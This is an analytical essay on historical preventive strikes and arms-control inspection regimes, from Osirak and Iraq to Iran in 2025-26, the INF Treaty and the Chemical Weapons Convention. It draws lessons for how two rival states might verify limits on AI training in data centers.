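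Iraqi scientists dispute the claim, later made by many American officials, that the raid kept nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands before the 1991 Gulf War. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the bomb work went on elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them", he said. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings and hide the heat they gave off. B would need to do the same to hide a data center from infrared satellites.

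Some of this comes from memoirs that contradict one another, and other insiders accused one memoirist, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Defenders of the raid say that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because it had to take this slower route. Reiter answers that Iraqi engineers had not yet solved the problems of designing a bomb, which they would have faced on either route.

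Israel may therefore have gained some time, but Iraq became more committed to its nuclear program and pursued it in secret. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* calls the raid a "preventive war paradox," political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for a military success that leaves the attacker less secure in the long term.

### Al-Shifa, 1998

The American strike on Sudan is the closest precedent for what A might do, because the United States acted on evidence it had collected covertly beside the suspected site. On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. Officials said that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in a chemistry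 magazine, reports that the sample was taken two months before the attack and analyzed a month later. Officials offered little other information.

US officials also believed that the plant belonged to Sudan's military industry and that Osama bin Laden had a stake in it. According to a declassified record from the Clinton Library (2026), analysts inferred the military connection from the soil sample, the military corporation's association with chemical weapons research, and bin Laden's links to the corporation. Treating that connection as an independent reason to suspect the plant therefore meant counting the soil sample twice. The evidence for bin Laden's stake was more direct. A defector who had managed money for him said that he had invested in the plant, and a separate source said that he owned it.

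After the strike, the chemist Thomas Tullius reported on samples from 13 places at the plant, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. Several laboratories tested them and found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). That outlet is partisan, and the plant's owner commissioned the tests. Samples taken after the strike also cannot show what was in the soil outside the fence two months before it. But if workers had made EMPTA there in quantity, the septic tank would probably have held some trace.

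The United States refused to allow an independent analysis of the soil and rejected Sudan's calls for a UN investigation, according to Human Rights Watch. Its explanations also kept changing. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* lists the link to bin Laden, the EMPTA, and a claim that the factory was making chemical weapons for Iraq.

In 2001 Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, gave testimony that partly corroborated the claim that al-Qaeda had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum, The New York Review of Books reported. But he was describing a different part of the city, so his testimony supports the general suspicion about al-Qaeda's work in Khartoum much better than the choice of target. The United States has neither proved its claim about the plant in public nor withdrawn it.

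Sudan had no means of retaliating. Its strongest response was to send the Security Council a 44-page study of the American evidence, by the researcher Michael Barletta, with its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. Barletta concluded that the plant had probably played no part in chemical weapons development. In 1999 Sudan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which brought it under international inspection, so the strike did not close the country to inspectors.

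An inspector who openly takes a soil sample can divide it, seal the parts, leave one with the host and send the rest to several laboratories, but a spy can do none of this. If A stole a job schedule from B's network, B could call it a forgery, and A would have to either leave the accusation unanswered or reveal how it got in.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Osirak, Iraq hid its nuclear program effectively. When the Gulf War air campaign began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993).

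The Security Council had made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let the UN verify that it had. Iraq agreed, but it had just lost a war and would remain under sanctions until it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 metric tons of chemical warfare agents, which could not have been done through spying or satellite surveillance.

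American intelligence agencies used the inspections for their own purposes. In January 1999 officials told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that the agencies had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to listen to Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraqi officials had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, often to obstruct legitimate inspections, but they now had proof that the complaint was partly true.

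UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days to punish it for limiting inspections. Iraq responded by keeping inspectors out for almost four years.

Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002, under threat of invasion. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and had Iraq destroy about 70 of the missiles. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said Iraq's cooperation had improved but was still incomplete, and the remaining work would take months. The American-led invasion began thirteen days later.

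The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country and questioned captured officials. It concluded in its 2004 final report that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had hoped to revive some of these programs once sanctions ended. American troops eventually found about 5,000 chemical shells, but these were left over from before 1991. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the years of occupation and insurgency that followed. Most of the losses from this mistaken attack came after Saddam's government had fallen.

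### Why Iraq looked guilty

Most Western intelligence services believed that Iraq still had banned weapons in 2003, and they had good reason to, because Saddam's government had been caught lying. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks full of uranium enrichment equipment, and until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons.

Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Inspectors listed them as unaccounted for, and foreign governments took this to mean Iraq was hiding them. B could end up in the same position if it abandoned a forbidden training run and wiped the logs to avoid embarrassment, because it would have erased the proof that the run had stopped.

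Saddam had other secrets to protect, including his own whereabouts. The security services that guarded him had also hidden weapons, so inspectors tracing those weapons kept arriving at buildings he wanted closed for unrelated reasons. After his capture, he told his FBI interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak Iraq was. A government that has disarmed may therefore want one rival to believe it and another to doubt it.

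Late in the crisis, even Iraq's attempts to comply looked like concealment. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted call in which an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove references to nerve agents from wireless instructions. Powell presented the call as evidence of a cover-up. Kevin Woods and two colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the American military, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that messages of this kind came from a real attempt to remove traces of old programs before the inspectors arrived. The call was consistent with both explanations, but analysts who were already sure of Iraq's guilt saw only a cover-up.

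Powell also described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. This claim came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence had questioned him, but American analysts had not. A contractor who tells A about a secret training run is similarly a single source whose listeners already suspect B.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The evidence against Iran was much stronger than the evidence against Iraq, though it did not show that Iran had a bomb. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.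 But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel disagreed and said Iran was moving toward one.

Israel attacked the day after the finding, and on June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on June 24. The Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's working enrichment plants.

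The attacks also left inspectors knowing far less. Before them, the IAEA had verified 98 percent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the end of June it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran suspended cooperation by law. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what happened next. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites that autumn. On November 20 the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 the agency saw on commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell what they were carrying.

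The strikes even prevented an inspection that Iran had accepted. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, but the attacks began first. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American-Iranian talks in Geneva that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, had attended as an adviser. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran retaliated far more widely, attacking the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait, which host American forces, and blockading the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade (Hitkari, *Enemy Within*, 2026). The Pentagon put the cost of the first week at $11.3 billion. Shafaq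 News reported that after three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear program had hardly changed.

The fighting eased with a ceasefire in April, but a June memorandum of understanding soon collapsed. On December 1 the two countries were still in a standoff over Hormuz, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). A few days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, set conditions for new talks and asked for an interim agreement that would also end the war in Lebanon (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*).

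Efforts to resume inspections have also failed so far. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any action there. In November Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran also told other IAEA members that the United States would learn whatever the inspectors learned, and that nobody could guarantee the information "would not be used for further attacks", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany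 called this stonewalling.

Both sides could be right. Iran has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out if it is hiding uranium, but it has a reason even if it is hiding nothing, because an inspector's report on what survived would also serve as a target list. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of deadlock, and the strikes made it worse by making misuse of inspections likely rather than just possible. Grossi said in October that the IAEA had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged sites, which is reassuring about the buildings but much less so about the uranium, since Iran could move it. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium remains at one site.

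A trained AI model would be even harder to destroy than the uranium, because B could keep copies in several cities. If A struck before training finished, B would still have its engineers, its methods and perhaps a partly trained model to resume from. The earlier calculation, which put the value of a strike at 20, assumed that the strike would avert the whole feared loss of 200. If it averts only half, its value falls to −10 (0.3 × 100 − 40). A strike has to avert two thirds of the loss to break even.

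### How Chinese commentators read the strikes

Some Chinese commentary on the June 2025 raid focused on China's own vulnerability. The Washington Times (2026) describes a report by a US Air Force think tank that found Chinese state media were worried about the safety of China's underground nuclear sites. Shortly after the raid, state television interviewed a military engineering professor who said China needed advanced defenses to protect them. The worry is plausible because China has thousands of underground military facilities, but an American military institute also has reasons to emphasize how much its bombers impressed a rival.

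Hitkari surveyed Chinese reactions to the 2026 war. Some analysts accepted that Washington had attacked because the nuclear talks were going badly. Others thought it wanted Iran's oil, or that President Trump was trying to distract voters. Huang Jing, a Shanghai professor, blamed a "gambler's mentality" and overconfidence after the American operation in Venezuela in January. An outlet associated with the Chinese military listed lessons from the war and called "blind faith in peace" the most damaging miscalculation.

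These statements came from a few commentators and official outlets, and some were propaganda for readers at home, so they cannot establish what China's leaders believe. They still suggest two problems for A if B is China. B may not believe that A only wants to check for a dangerous model, since Chinese analysts disagreed about whether a stated concern about nuclear weapons was genuine. B has also seen the United States attack a country twice while diplomacy was under way, so it may think that inspection talks would not protect it, or that A would use them to choose targets.

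### Attacking a rival that can hit back

All the targets were much weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. How much each retaliated depended on what it could do. Iraq did nothing in 1981 because it was already fighting a war, and Sudan wrote to the UN in 1998. Iran, the strongest of them, disrupted the world's oil supply. A nuclear-armed B could do far more, so the mild responses in 1981 and 1998 are poor evidence of how it would react.

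Governments also picked these targets partly because the target states were weak. The United States studied an attack on China's nuclear program before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it. In the 1990s it considered striking North Korea's reactor but did not. Gary Luck, an American general, had warned that if it did, the North Koreans "will be coming south" (quoted in Reiter). A list of actual strikes omits such cases, which most resemble a confrontation between A and B.

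The problems with evidence apply better to AI, because they do not depend on the target's strength. A covert sample is just as hard to verify in a powerful country as in a poor one, and a powerful government can refuse inspectors for longer. The IAEA at least had a treaty to cite when Iran shut it out. If there is no agreement on AI, B could close its data centers to inspectors after an attack without breaking any promise.

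One recent attack did hit a nuclear-armed state. In June 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and struck about 40 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones, so a nuclear-armed government can evidently suffer a serious attack, even on its nuclear forces, without using nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines. If A struck B's data centers in peacetime, B's leaders would have to decide, perhaps very quickly, whether it was the only attack or the first of many.

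## How agreed inspections have worked between rivals

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on inspections that would let them ban all nuclear tests. Both had nuclear weapons, so neither could force inspectors on the other, and the talks failed because they could not agree on a handful of visits a year. Twenty-five years later, thirty Americans were living beside a Soviet missile factory with Moscow's permission. Much of the change was political, but negotiators had also found better rules, some of which states A and B could use for data centers.

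### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could detect most underground nuclear tests from far away, but they could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for twenty visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The Soviet Union usually offered three, and it withdrew that offer in late 1961.

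In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but only two or three a year, the Arms Control Association reports. He seems to have thought the Americans had come down to about that number. Kennedy replied that the only figure his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned was eight to ten.

By April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were asking for seven inspections. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), they called the gap between three and seven real but not impossible to close. Privately, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and the details later, while Kennedy and Macmillan did not want to fix a number until they knew how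 the inspections would work.

If twenty visits covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about a hundred such tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and the inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty visits would have had a 90 percent chance of catching at least one test, seven a 53 percent chance, and three a 27 percent chance. The Americans had therefore already given up 37 percentage points by coming down from twenty visits to seven, and would have lost another 26 by accepting three. Real inspectors would have had better odds with any number of visits, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors.

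Khrushchev disliked the idea of any inspectors. He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspection were trying to bring in spies, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Coe and Vaynman modeled this trade-off between transparency and security. Khrushchev had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would help open up Soviet society. Burr and Montford add that American data from the late 1950s wrongly suggested that tests were even harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought, which hardened the American position.

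The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections. They then reached agreement in twelve days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and those tests became routine. A and B could reach a similarly quick deal by limiting only what satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centers, but B could then train whatever it liked inside the data centers it was allowed.

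### Living beside the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them in three years. In the first round of inspections, which lasted 60 days in the summer of 1988, American inspectors carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors carried out 31 at American sites, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

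A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. Visits to missile bases could not settle whether the factory was still making SS-20s, so the treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose Votkinsk, and the Soviets chose a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

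The inspectors stayed outside the factories, patrolling the fence and checking what came out of the gate. At Magna, Utah, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through each week, and the Soviet team used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any large load was bigger than the first stage of a banned missile. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres, which they could leave only with an escort and after asking a day ahead. Soviet officials there often brought up how their own inspectors were being treated at Magna.

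The worst dispute was about an X-ray machine. The Americans wanted to scan railcars leaving Votkinsk to make sure no SS-20 was inside a permitted missile's canister. On March 1, 1990, Soviet officials refused to let them scan a railcar because Moscow had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. On March 9, the Soviets moved that car out of the American compound and sent out two more without scans. The Americans took photographs and had one canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described his protest as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then.

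Experts from both countries spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the procedures. The machine was working by the end of the month, according to an official American history published by the Federation of American Scientists. In the meantime, inspectors could use their treaty right to photograph a disputed missile and look inside its canister. Tape measures worked from the first day of monitoring, but it took twenty months to get the machine into use. If inspectors of data centers need new instruments, B's engineers will probably want a long time to examine them.

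Inspectors at a gate could check a limit on AI chips in much the same way, by counting the crates that go in and out. This wouldn't work for a ban on training a particular model, because a finished model can be sent over a network or carried out on a small drive.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. It provided for 12 types of inspection and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, allowed up to 28 short-notice visits a year. One type was for suspect sites, but it covered only facilities on a list that both sides had agreed in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows that these visits counted toward the same quota of 15 as routine checks of declared data. Each suspect-site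 visit therefore left a government with one fewer routine check that year.

The hosts kept important protections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that they could cover warheads while inspectors counted them, and could suspend nearly all verification while they dispersed their nuclear forces in a crisis. Both governments accepted the suspension rule to protect their forces from a first strike, but it meant inspections could stop just when each side was most afraid of the other.

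Agreed inspections have also ended when a treaty expired or one side withdrew its consent. American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired, and Russia did not want factory monitoring in the next treaty, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). Under that treaty, New START, the two sides carried out 33 inspections in the first eleven months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. They agreed to stop inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia refused an American attempt to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

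New START expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year without verification, but the United States did not accept before the deadline. By then, American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. A visit to a missile base could have helped to settle that sort of doubt.

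### Who inspects whom

These treaties follow a wider pattern. At an online event in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 procedures for checking compliance, from 31 arms control agreements, by who carries them out (*Who Watches?*, 2026). They used a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the same 99 procedures but count 33 treaties, which hardly affects the percentages.

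In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 procedures, or 95 percent. In agreements among many states, they do so in 53 percent, and an international body does the rest. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means come from two-party agreements. Judging by these precedents, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors rather than a new agency.

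International bodies handle only about a fifth of all the procedures, but they handle 9 of the 13 that deal with a challenge to a state's compliance. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. That may be right, since B would find a report from an international team harder to dismiss than one from A. But the same bodies also do the routine inspections under those treaties, so drafters may simply have given them the extra job.

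These figures count the procedures that negotiators wrote down, not how well they worked, so a procedure that nobody has ever used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week. A single detailed treaty such as START I can also contribute many entries. The database contains only agreements that states reached, so it leaves out the comprehensive test ban that failed in 1963. Individual cases are better evidence of how well inspections work when one side suspects the other of cheating.

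### Stockholm, 1986

In September 1986, thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, adopted the Stockholm Document. They wanted to make it harder to disguise an invasion as a military exercise. Each promised to give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect, and the host could not refuse. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. The two governments could argue about whether the suspicion was reasonable, but this could not delay the visit. The host could keep inspectors out of sensitive places, but was supposed to keep those areas few and small.

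Quotas protected the hosts, since no state had to accept more than three inspections a year or more than one from the same country. In August 1987 American officers used the new right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and other governments on both sides soon requested inspections too. The Soviet government had called such visits espionage for decades, but within about two years they became routine for European militaries.

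The quotas probably helped make inspections routine, because a government with an allowance of visits can use one without implying that it has caught a violation. Troops and tanks were also unusually easy to inspect. Inspectors could see tanks in a field without learning how they worked, and a host could not hide 13,000 soldiers in 36 hours, whereas B could delete the records of a training run in much less time.

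### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created a much stronger right. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, to resolve a concern about compliance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, and the host can't lawfully refuse them.

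The organization's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, but only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Abstentions and absences therefore help the inspection go ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection would instead need 30 of 51 votes to start, so a state with many friends could block one much more easily.

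The host can still slow the inspectors down. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and can then spend several days negotiating which perimeter they may enter. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, so it may have five days or more to prepare. In the meantime, it must record the vehicles leaving the site. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

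Managed access then limits what inspectors see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If the host closes an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is there. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that inspectors may also learn about closed areas by interviewing people who work at the site.

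One of the permitted precautions is to log off computer systems. This barely hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, because they can still test the pipes for traces of nerve agent. At a data center, it would hide nearly everything they had come to check. A and B would need a different form of managed access that lets inspectors measure a computation without seeing its contents.

The United States has also made an exception for itself. A 1998 law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. The United States would presumably condemn another member that refused an inspection on the same grounds.

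No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran for years of violating the convention but did not request one. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France attacked sites in Syria with missiles after an apparent chemical attack on the town of Douma. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist, wondered why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines his question.

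The attacking governments wanted to punish Syria and deter it from using chemical weapons again, and inspectors could have done neither. Russia could not easily have gathered the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection, but it could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council afterwards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a general problem, and argue that states do not request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful protector.

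The risk of finding nothing probably matters too, because a clean result would have strengthened the accused government's position even if that government had moved the evidence in time, as some American officials believed had happened on the *Yinhe*. The accuser might also have to reveal an intelligence source to direct inspectors to the right building. Because the convention encourages members to treat the challenge inspection as a last resort, requesting one looks like declaring the other government guilty. Under the Stockholm Document, governments asked for visits on much weaker grounds.

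The right to a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if it is never used, because a government considering a secret plant knows that inspectors could come. Nobody can tell how often it has deterred cheating. But A should not assume that it would use a challenge inspection just because a treaty allowed one.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over three years. According to Baker, the first inspections found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it claimed, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

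Inspectors thought they could answer the question from nuclear waste at two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon reactor. American satellite images suggested that North Korea had tried to hide one of them. North Korea replied that both were military sites unconnected to the nuclear program. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, and its governing board gave North Korea a month to comply.

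On March 12 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, which no state had ever done. It complained about a large military exercise the United States and South Korea had just resumed, and about the agency's use of American intelligence. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, it suspended the decision after talks with Washington.

The crisis got worse in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past operation. The United States considered bombing the reactor at the time. Under a deal that October, North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors, and inspectors stayed to watch the freeze. The special inspection had to wait until much of the construction of the new reactors was finished, and construction never got that far. North Korea left the treaty in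 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

North Korea's nuclear program was already under way, but the demand brought the dispute to a head. North Korea almost certainly had something to hide, and it also had no way to ask for anything in return. It could not inspect American bases, and nothing limited how many more sites the agency could ask about. Because the board's deadline was public, Kim Il Sung's government could not have complied without appearing to back down.

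B could react to a demand from A in the same way. If a treaty lets members withdraw, demanding an inspection under it can lead B to leave, and A would then lose the routine inspections too.

### Kumchang-ri, 1999

North Korea responded differently to the next suspicion. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon. Some officials feared that it would hold a new reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, in breach of the 1994 deal, which gave the Americans no right to inspect the site.

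North Korea denied the accusation and at one point asked for $300 million for a visit. The two governments negotiated until March 1999, when North Korea agreed to "satisfactory access" and invited an American delegation for May. It also agreed to a second visit a year later and to more if concerns remained. The United States announced food aid and help growing potatoes, and denied that it was paying for access.

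The visitors found a large network of empty, unfinished tunnels. In June the State Department said that the site contained no reactor or separation plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for the kind of reactor North Korea had at Yongbyon. It added that North Korea could adapt them for another purpose with a lot of work. A second visit in May 2000 found no change. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for.

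The Americans learned without attacking Kumchang-ri that their suspicions about it had been wrong, or at least premature. North Korea had nine months to remove any equipment, but it could not easily have changed the size of the halls, so the empty tunnels were fairly good evidence. Nine months is longer than many training runs last, however, so if A and B had to negotiate each visit from scratch, the run would probably be over before the inspectors arrived.

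### Visits to biological sites

Among the older cases, biological weapons are the closest to AI, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the weapons but set up no inspections. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described an enormous secret weapons program. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet government in private, and in January 1991 the Soviets let American and British experts visit four of the institutes he had named.

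The experts saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and gave implausible answers, and the experts left convinced that the program was real. The hosts insisted it was all for defense or public health, and the visitors found nothing that could force them to admit otherwise. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites in return. One of its members, Ken Alibek, later defected and said that he had seen no sign of an American weapons program, but that his superiors wanted a report that found one.

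Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed and ordered it to stop. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to any nonmilitary biological site at any time, with the right to take samples and interview staff. Visitors would have to protect commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had worked out the rules.

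American and British teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams went to Britain and the United States, where they visited facilities owned by the drug company Pfizer. They were particularly interested in an Indiana plant that the US government had built during the Second World War to produce biological weapons. Pfizer had long since converted it to make antibiotics, but the Russians found its history and surviving equipment suspicious. American drug companies, worried about their trade secrets and reputations, became more hostile to biological inspections in general.

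The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to inspectors. The visits supported what Pasechnik had said, but defectors and Yeltsin's admission did more to settle the question than anything the inspectors saw. The inspectors' task would have been easier if they had been looking for something with no innocent use.

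Inspectors at a data center would face the same difficulty. If the staff refuse to discuss one hall, B can cite commercial secrecy, and may be telling the truth. If B then visits an American cloud company and meets the same refusal, it can make an accusation of its own.

### What the better rules had in common

| Inspection | Agreed before the dispute? | Could both sides inspect? | Main limit | Who decided | Result |
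|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Yes | Yes | Three a year for each host, 48 hours each | The state making the request | Became routine |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Yes | Yes | 84 hours | The state making the request, unless 31 Council members object | Never used |
| North Korea, 1993 | Only in general terms | No | None on the number of sites | The IAEA's board | Refused |
| Kumchang-ri | No | No | Two visits, with more possible | The two governments | Empty tunnels |
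| Biological sites | No | Yes | No military sites | The governments involved | Stalled |

Consent given before a dispute saves time. Under the Stockholm Document, inspectors arrived within 36 hours, whereas the Americans waited nine months to enter Kumchang-ri. Advance consent also spares the host some embarrassment, because B can admit inspectors to honor a rule it chose rather than to obey A. But the challenge inspection shows that advance consent is not enough, because someone still has to request the inspection.

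Reciprocity had mixed effects. At Votkinsk and Magna, it gave each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently, since its own people lived under the same rules. During the biological visits, it let Russia change the subject. This may be because the missile inspectors were measuring objects, while the biologists were judging intentions. If A and B inspect each other's data centers, they will probably do better to count chips or measure power than to argue about what a laboratory is really for.

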